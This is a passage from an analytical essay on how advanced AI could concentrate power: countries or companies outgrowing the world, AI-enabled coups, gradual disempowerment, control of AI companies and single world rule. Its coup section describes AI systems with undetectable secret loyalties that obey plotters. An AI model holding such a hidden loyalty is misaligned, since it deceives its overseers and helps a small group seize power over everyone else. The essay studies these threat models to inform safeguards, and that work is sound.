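The minority could try to buy permission, but that gets harder as more people must consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's agreement when only each individual knows how much they would gain or lose. Under mild conditions, the chance that the group agrees to something worthwhile approaches zero as the group grows. Krier would replace many bans with prices and charge people who keep demanding absurd sums for their consent. That might work, but the charge is a form of compulsion, and somebody must have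 the power to impose it.

Voting rules also differ in purpose. Some try to give people what they want, while others treat votes as evidence about the right answer, and Forethought points out that the two approaches can lead to very different outcomes. The second could work well if most people are somewhat reliable about morality. But if only one person in a million has the correct values, it will probably treat that person's vote as a mistake, whereas a rule that gives everyone some of what they want could still leave that person a share. People may also vote to show loyalty to a group, in which case their votes would reveal little about what they value or believe under either approach.

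A constitution could protect minorities by letting everyone use their own resources as they liked unless they harmed others, but lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as harm. Forethought notes that existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not cover every threat that could destroy value, which suggests that harm is hard to define. A rule loose enough to let people create unfamiliar kinds of happy minds might also let someone create suffering minds as a threat.

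## How one country or company could outgrow or overpower the rest

Value trade and shared goods both depend on having many power-holders. A single country might end that situation by outgrowing all the others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes two ways a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Its growth could accelerate until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output, or it could claim the resources of space before others did. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

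### How a small lead becomes a large one

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country today cannot easily turn extra output into extra workers. With advanced AI, it could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

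In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Its output then follows the curve 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date when the formula gives infinite output. A follower one year behind on the same path has an output of 1/(T + 1 − t), so the leader's output is 1 + 1/(T − t) times as large.

| Time left before T | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's size relative to follower |
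|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.1 year | 10 | 0.91 | 11 times |
| 0.01 year | 100 | 0.99 | 101 times |

The follower always stays exactly one year behind, but the growth rate rises each year, so the leader becomes larger relative to the follower. Under steady exponential growth of 3 per cent a year, a one-year lead would keep the leader 1.03 times as large for ever.

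No real economy could follow this curve to the end, since output at the bottom of the table would be doubling in less than two days. But much slower growth is enough for the argument to hold. If both economies eventually double every d years, a lead of L years makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as large as the other. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. Once both economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

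### Whether growth would accelerate

Forecasts of hyperbolic growth have failed before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed long before then.

AI could speed up growth by adding AI researchers who produce more ideas, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback from research and from higher output is strong enough to outweigh this increasing difficulty. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek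 (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that self-replicating machines alone would dramatically raise growth, while automated research alone might not.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks people must still do act as weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. In his view, growth would accelerate only after machines had taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a million researchers can't always divide a problem into a million useful parts, though it still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. Both objections mostly concern when growth would speed up,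 and a lead would still compound if it did.

### Why the follower would catch up, and how the leader could prevent it

Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration. Suppose output in the table cannot rise above 100, because technology has reached its limits and every available resource is in use. The leader reaches 100 at 0.01 year before T, when the follower's output is about 1. A year later the follower also reaches 100, and the leader keeps no advantage unless it has used its year of overwhelming superiority to take something the follower cannot copy.

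Space has the energy a country would need to outgrow the rest. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would control more than 99.9 per cent of the energy available in the solar system. Other countries could still learn all of its technology, but they would have far less energy to run it. Davidson thinks such a country could plausibly go on to control everything beyond the solar system as well.

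The leader could stay dominant even if it claimed resources only in proportion to its output. If it produced 90 per cent of world output while ahead and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, it would still hold that much of the solar system after everyone else had caught up technologically.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take nearly all the resources in space. Other countries would see that this would leave them at the leader's mercy, and they might insist on their own 40 per cent. But the first country to reach those resources may be able to claim far more than its share, and others would have less reason to resist a leader that could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

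### Why a leader needs half the world economy

The simple model assumes that each country grows alone, but countries that trade grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, before it can cut off the others without being outgrown.

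Davidson thinks the United States or China could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce over 70 per cent of the total. The same increase would take China to two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, since its rise took four centuries, began long before industrialisation and still left 92 per cent of output elsewhere. A group of allies could reach a majority more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

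Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on foreign suppliers. Making semiconductors takes many steps, which are spread across different countries. Without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, an American chip industry would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

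This reply assumes that a break would hurt everyone equally. If the leader relied on its suppliers more than they relied on it, an embargo could push it below half.

Members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. Suppose 100 people each control 1 per cent of output. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who fear being outgrown later might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc held together by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

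### Copying, taxes and attack

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. AI spreads quickly too. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time, which made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its AI lets rivals train their own systems on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

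Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell their technology abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by helping a German factory build robots. Each sale would benefit both firms, but it would also help Germany learn to make the technology itself. An American government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many profitable sales, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese ones.

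Other governments could also tax production in their countries, even if American companies owned the robots. If most new robots were abroad, their output would count as foreign output.

A commenter on the essay was unconvinced by this, arguing that European companies once built mines, railways and factories across Africa and Asia, often through peaceful trade, and the host populations did not end up in control. The commenter also doubted that tax revenue would buy a share of distant galaxies if a single coalition had all the spacecraft. Davidson replied that money could buy the AI and machinery needed to build spacecraft. The commenter answered that the leader would keep its best technology for itself, so the followers would soon have nothing to bargain with.

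Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A US-led alliance might withhold technology from authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips, and a small group that had seized power in a coup might withhold it from everyone else.

Rivals might use force to stop the leader before it outgrows or overpowers them. Davidson deliberately sets this possibility aside, and the commenter's case for a quick victory assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a strong enough blockade. A leader that openly cuts off technology and trade warns its rivals and gives them a reason to act while they still can.

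### Whether a lead of months is enough

The time followers need to copy a technology matters only relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, illustrated this with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft could easily beat those built 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo inferred that a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could have conquered the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at over 30 per cent.

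Conquest takes more than better weapons. Kokotajlo thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, but a reader replied that going back in time would have cut Germany off from the foreign trade its army depended on. Nuclear weapons are a larger obstacle. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that a first strike would remain a huge gamble even with advanced AI, partly because no country can test one on the real target.

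Keeping a lead is also difficult. England passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo argued, however, that one AI project would leak less than a whole economy, and that spying would not become 100 times faster just because research did.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents discoveries that everyone can use, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

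This correction also applies to Davidson's first argument. The follower in the table stays a full year behind because neither side learns from the other. If most progress came from shared discoveries, the gap would shrink as growth sped up. A project that produced a large share of all progress could still keep its lead. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

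The commenter who disagreed with Davidson about taxes similarly argued that a short lead could matter. If the leader's research ran at 100 times normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to understand a new product, and it would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too, and that he saw no obvious reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying. The commenter answered that their AI would be six months behind and therefore far worse.

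Davidson then considered what a six-month lead might mean in a very fast intelligence explosion. The leader could have a million times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Davidson compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Davidson accepted that German engineers using Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up.

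They still disagreed about whether the followers could catch up in time. Davidson expects software progress to level off, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots then took years to multiply, the followers would have time to recover. The commenter expects the software and industrial stages to overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before anyone caught up. On this view, even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

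Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends heavily on the speed of the explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. At three times the current pace, a six-month lead equals 18 months of today's progress, which seems far from decisive. At 100 times the current pace, the same lead equals 50 years.

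### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead lasts. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time. A lead of any size can therefore qualify, but only if it is growing.

The model compares two economic blocs. In its simplest form it follows two gaps between them, both on a logarithmic scale: x is the gap in the quality of their AI, and z is the gap in how widely they use it. With simplified symbols, and once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

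rate of change of x = −ax + bz

rate of change of z = cx − dz

The gaps close by themselves at rates a and d, as knowledge spreads and late adopters catch up. The other two terms widen the gaps, because wider use of AI generates experience and data that improve it (b), and better AI encourages wider use (c). If a and d are positive, the lead fades when ad is greater than bc and grows when ad is less than bc.

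In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, *a* and *d* are both 0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The lead fades because *ad* (0.0625) is larger than *bc* (0.005). In the "development flywheel" case, *a* and *d* are both 0.2, while *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Here *bc* (0.81) is larger than *ad* (0.04), so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. The lead also grows in an intelligence explosion, where *a* is negative because better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI.

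A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres. It can then use its AI more widely, which improves the AI and raises its income again. If this loop is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader instead of helping the follower, which cannot afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. The lead faded in about 21 per cent of them. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income on it every year. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

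Longer head starts produced more extreme results. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, a three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 46 per cent of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62 per cent. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of all runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The hardware loop drove nearly all of the remaining 4 per cent.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma randomly drew the model's values. The range for how strongly AI progress feeds on itself ran from −0.3 to 0.5. Positive values produce an intelligence explosion, so roughly five eighths of the simulations included one by design. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, and it assumes that copying gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that dropping this last assumption could turn endless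 divergence into a very large but finite gap. The simulations show that a lead can last without an intelligence explosion, but they don't measure how likely a lasting lead or an explosion is.

The follower's chances of stopping the leader from pulling away depend on what is causing the gap to grow. Sytsma simulated a policy that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware, starting when the leader is five times as rich as the follower. A medium-strength version prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier generally worked better. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might also be unable to impose such controls, which is another reason to act early.

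### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all the world's high-quality cognitive labour, but other people would still own about $400 trillion of buildings, machines and other productive capital.

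The company would have to build more than that before a rival caught up. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of robots and factories that can copy themselves, and its monopoly lasts nine more months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion.

Davidson later decided that this was too pessimistic about the company's chances, because its AI would be far better by the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the race to build robots would really matter. In the discussion, Davidson suggested a more plausible case in which the company has $250 billion of capital and a six-month lead. It would then need almost 11 doublings, or one about every 17 days, and Davidson would still bet against the company managing that.

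Other companies could also refuse to help. ASML might wait six months and work with the leader's rival instead, or demand a large share of the profits. The commenter replied that the leader could buy ASML or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought doing without ASML would delay the leader by months, but conceded that ASML's wait would be useless if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years. Governments would also have strong security reasons to step in, since a company with that much industry could make weapons.

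One advantage a company has over a country is that it can more easily refuse deals that help others catch up. A country controlled by a small group would have the same advantage, especially if obedient AI ran its government and much of its economy. The countries or companies best able to outgrow everyone else are therefore likely to be ones where few people hold power, which are also the worst for value trade. In a large country whose citizens all kept some power, a minority with the correct values could still bargain with the others after the rest of the world had lost its influence. A small ruling group would be much less likely to include anyone with those values.

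## How power could concentrate inside a state or a company

Power can be balanced between countries even if few people hold it. Suppose dictators ruled all of the world's 200 or so countries, and each shared control with four associates. The world would have about 1,000 power-holders, probably too few to include anyone with the correct values if those values are rare. Two rival democracies with 100 million citizens each would have 200 million power-holders, as long as ordinary citizens kept real influence. But according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour.

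### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation to govern. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and if a government badly mistreats the people they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Officials and judges have some discretion in applying the law, which they can use to soften or obstruct a ruler's commands.

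Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real coups have better odds than the first figure implies, because soldiers influence one another and often join whichever side they expect to win. Even so, plotters have had to persuade, frighten or deceive many people.

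In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group take over a state without needing many other people's help. Forethought's summary of their analysis describes three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution. They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, so that a system that seems to serve the government serves someone else. And a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

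The proposed safeguards are meant to replace the checks that people used to provide. Developers could require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Thorough testing could help detect hidden loyalties, and strong information security could limit what even senior executives can do with the most capable systems. Several branches of government could oversee military AI, and transparency rules could help outsiders notice danger early.

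AI systems could be a stronger check on unlawful orders than human soldiers, or a much weaker one. A plot that relies on 1,000 soldiers can fail because of any one of them, but 1,000 copies of the same AI will probably all make the same decision. The whole force will refuse if its developers have succeeded in making the AI law-abiding, but it will obey if someone has given the AI a secret loyalty.

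Buying military AI from several providers, which Forethought also suggests, would reduce this dependence on one system. But it protects a country only if the other systems can block the one that goes wrong. Suppose there are three providers, and plotters have an independent 10 per cent chance of subverting each one's systems. If they need all three, their chance of success is 0.1 per cent. If any one is enough, their chance is 27 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent chance they would have with a single provider.

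Law-abiding AI also protects citizens only as well as the law does. An elected leader might legally change the constitution and then give lawful orders to silence opponents. In an established dictatorship, the ruler already controls the law. A system that only checks legality would carry out the kind of legal but monstrous orders that human soldiers have sometimes refused. Forethought says it has not examined its proposals in depth and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

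### From wages to ownership

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting it, if people lose their income from work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Much of the rest goes to the owners of capital, which is everything productive other than labour, such as machines and buildings.

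In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that workers have kept such a large share of income because capital and labour have so far needed each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and workers become more valuable. This has limited how far accumulating capital alone can increase inequality. Once robots and computers can replace workers, extra capital stays useful without extra labour, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

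Far fewer people live off capital than off wages. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the public shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Property, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of this poorer group's wealth, and Trammell and Patel do not expect an ordinary house to gain much value from automation.

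Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation, the income coefficient might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient they know of for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

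Inequality would probably not settle there, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only their founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Small differences in returns could matter a great deal once growth is fast. If the richest 1 per cent's shares grew by 60 per cent a year and everyone else's by 50 per cent, the richest 1 per cent would go from owning 54 per cent of all shares to 99 per cent in about 70 years.

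This process rewards saving, which could help the patient altruists whom MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Trammell and Patel expect charitable foundations that spend slowly to gain a larger share of income. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A foundation with the correct values could therefore become an important party to a bargain. But it would compete with family trusts following the same strategy, and most people alive then would still have very little to offer.

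Ownership also gives people bargaining power only while someone enforces it. Replying to the essay, a commenter who had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, would probably end up owning most capital, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital that human investors could not follow and AI would have better information. Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on machines remaining property.

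### Disempowerment without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues combine the loss of wages and the loss of cooperation into a broader argument. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reasons to educate people and give them political rights. They argue that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later by investing in education and the rule of law.

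Gradual disempowerment means people lose this influence step by step as AI replaces them, even if nobody intends it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. A government may automate its army because a rival has done so. Companies that profit from automation can then spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

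People might live very well during much of this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which incomes rise and public services improve while citizens lose their say in how the economy and government work. That could satisfy many people's everyday wants, but it would be bad for value trade because people who live on a state allowance have nothing to withhold from the state.

The allowance itself might not last. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that financiers, skilled professionals and workers have always depended on one another, and that AI could end this dependence. Elites would then have no incentive to support a universal basic income and might undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

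### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a government is freer to ignore its citizens. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

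The history of oil states only partly supports this argument. Saudi Arabia and Qatar provide generous benefits to their citizens while their ruling families keep control. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. Political scientists disagree about how far oil itself causes autocracy, since many oil-rich autocracies were already autocratic before the oil money arrived. These cases suggest that oil can help rulers who are already unaccountable, but they do not show that an established democracy would collapse if its revenue stopped depending on workers.

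Oil states also still need people. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the Shah's export revenue, and the monarchy fell the following February after the army declared itself neutral. A government with automated oil fields and a loyal automated army would have faced neither problem. Income from automated capital could also eventually be nearly all of the world's income, whereas Trammell and Patel put the share from natural resources at about 5 per cent. Even Norway's success is limited reassurance, because its government still depends on Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

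### Whether voters could keep power spread out

As long as democracy survives, voters could tax the owners of capital and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution politically easier for two reasons. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

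Collecting the tax would be harder, because investors can move capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines in place but makes all new investments in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade, or within a year if capital earns 100 per cent. Robot factories that need no local workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into space.

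In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) finds that when a country relies on foreign-owned technology, ownership gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax on its residents cannot reach it. A land tax would avoid this problem because land cannot be moved, but Trammell and Patel think natural resources would earn too small a share of income for it to limit inequality. They conclude that countries would need to coordinate their taxes on capital. A country that refused might attract so much investment that it outgrew the others and no longer feared their sanctions.

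Even if every country enforced a tax on autonomous AI systems, taking more now would leave less to grow. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat this as a harvesting problem, in which the best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

Taxing owners to give everyone an income need not spread ownership. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but a few people would still end up owning all the capital. To spread power as well as income, they favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, high taxes on large inheritances and perhaps a grant of capital to every child. Governments could also help small savers pool their money so that they earn the same returns as large investors. If the state owned everything, it could share the income equally, but citizens would depend entirely on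 keeping control of the state.

The main disagreement is over whether ordinary people could keep control. According to one theory, democracy spread because industrial workers were economically important and easy to organise, in which case it may not outlast their importance. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power, and that this ability may stay widespread. They hope a society could preserve enough of it to give people a say without putting everyone in danger. The commenter who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* found this unconvincing, because biological weapons, for instance, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people could threaten the state, its rulers would also have a reason to keep the population small and under control.

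This reply seems right about the long run, and relying on threats would also undermine value trade. But people may act before threats are all they have left. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the next and no serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, not only to what it has already done, so political conflict could change its course early. There is a precedent in the industrial revolution. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolution.

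But workers in the industrial revolution could strike and revolt, and factories still needed them afterwards. So Jedlička's objection is strongest before AI can replace most workers and soldiers. Citizens who secured constitutional protections and a share of capital then would be in a much better position than those who waited.

Capable AI advisers could help them do so. Forethought proposes giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advice on how to keep power democratic, and building communication tools that autocrats would find hard to censor. Good advice could help people spot a dangerous law or organise against it while they can still vote, strike and refuse orders. It would help less once they had lost those powers, and even less if the government or a single company controlled the advisers.

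### Who controls a leading AI company

Forethought argues that whoever develops superintelligence will have to decide whose instructions it follows, and that the obvious choice is to give the developer's governing board the final say. If that AI came to do nearly all the world's work, the board's rules about directors and votes could affect the global balance of power.

Buying shares does not necessarily give people a say in such decisions. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) gives the example of SpaceX, where Elon Musk has a right to about 42 per cent of the profits but controls more than 80 per cent of the votes. Dual-class share structures have become common. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites figures showing that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than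 one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, it described an unusual arrangement that separates the right to profits from the right to make decisions.

| Who holds the shares | Share of profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors and other Class A holders | Yes | Together, at most 49.9% of the vote on most matters |
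| The seven co-founders, through one special share | None from this share | 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one special share | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | No vote unless the law requires one |

According to the filing, public investors generally will not affect the result of any vote. According to Lichtenberg, each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in the company, but they can do this without losing control. If no majority of the founders agrees, their special share is voted the way the public votes. That share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's special share never expires.

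The structure divides power between two small groups: the founders, who cannot choose most of the directors, and the trustees, who cannot outvote the founders on other matters. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the trustees fill vacancies in the trust themselves. If the trust picks one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

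If all the trust's seats were filled, seven founders and five trustees would have most of the formal control. If one person in 100 would come to hold the correct values, a random group of 12 would have an 11 per cent chance of including at least one such person. The founders and trustees are not a random group, and governments, customers and rival developers all limit what they can do. Competition helps because customers who can switch suppliers are harder to coerce, but several competing companies could still leave most people without power if each were run by only a few people.

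Formal control may also fail when people test it. Fortune (2026), reporting on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counts only three for-profit companies that have tried letting guardians of a mission overrule investors, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes one as a spectacular failure and says another has already melted down once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then brought him back within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

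The employees had no formal right to choose the chief executive, but the company was worth little without them. AI that can do their work would remove that leverage. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on one director in some circumstances, and that right does not depend on how useful they are. But a company that automates most of its work could have very few employees left to vote, and its managers would choose those employees.

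## Whether the world tends toward single rule, and whether single rule would last

A lead held by one country, company or faction threatens trade between value systems most if it ends in lasting rule over the whole world. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with one agency at the top. In 2005, he thought this more likely true than not.

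### Why Bostrom expects a singleton

People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. A worldwide organisation would continue the trend. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI would make it easier to run. An agency with a large enough technological lead could also impose single rule and then stop anyone else from catching up.

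People might also choose single rule. Independent states find it hard to stop arms races, or a race to settle space that uses up the resources they are competing for. If such problems get worse, support for a common authority may grow, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. But Bostrom accepts that cryptography could make central control harder, and that people may successfully resist single rule if its drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits.

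The hypothesis covers more than world dictatorship. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, Bostrom would count them as a singleton even without a common government. But a world government would not count if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

AI could quickly bring the world under single rule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, might become a world government without anyone planning it. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent rivals from building superintelligence. The project could choose whether to give power back, though other countries might force it to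 share power by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

### What the long-run trend shows

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million self-governing units around 1500 BC, most of them villages. By the time of the lecture there were 193. Carneiro thought that the trend, if it continued, would end with the world politically unified. At the same average pace, the number would halve about every 310 years and reach one around the year 4350.

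The long-run decline in the number of independent political units has had reversals, such as the rise in the number of states when colonies became independent in the twentieth century. Carneiro's explanation of the decline also gives a reason to doubt that it will continue forever. In Carneiro's view, war merged villages into larger units only where the losers had nowhere to go. Defeated villagers in Amazonia could clear another patch of forest and stay independent. On the coast of Peru, people farmed narrow valleys with desert on both sides, so the losers had to submit. Settlers who could escape to other stars would be more like the Amazonian villagers, and the number of independent units might rise again.

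*Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) uses an "effective number" of polities that gives more weight to large ones. For example, four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land count as three. Over 5,000 years, the effective number fell from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. If extended, both curves reach one around the year 4000. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) makes a similar forecast from 289 archaeological cases and calls it an exercise in "archaeomancy".

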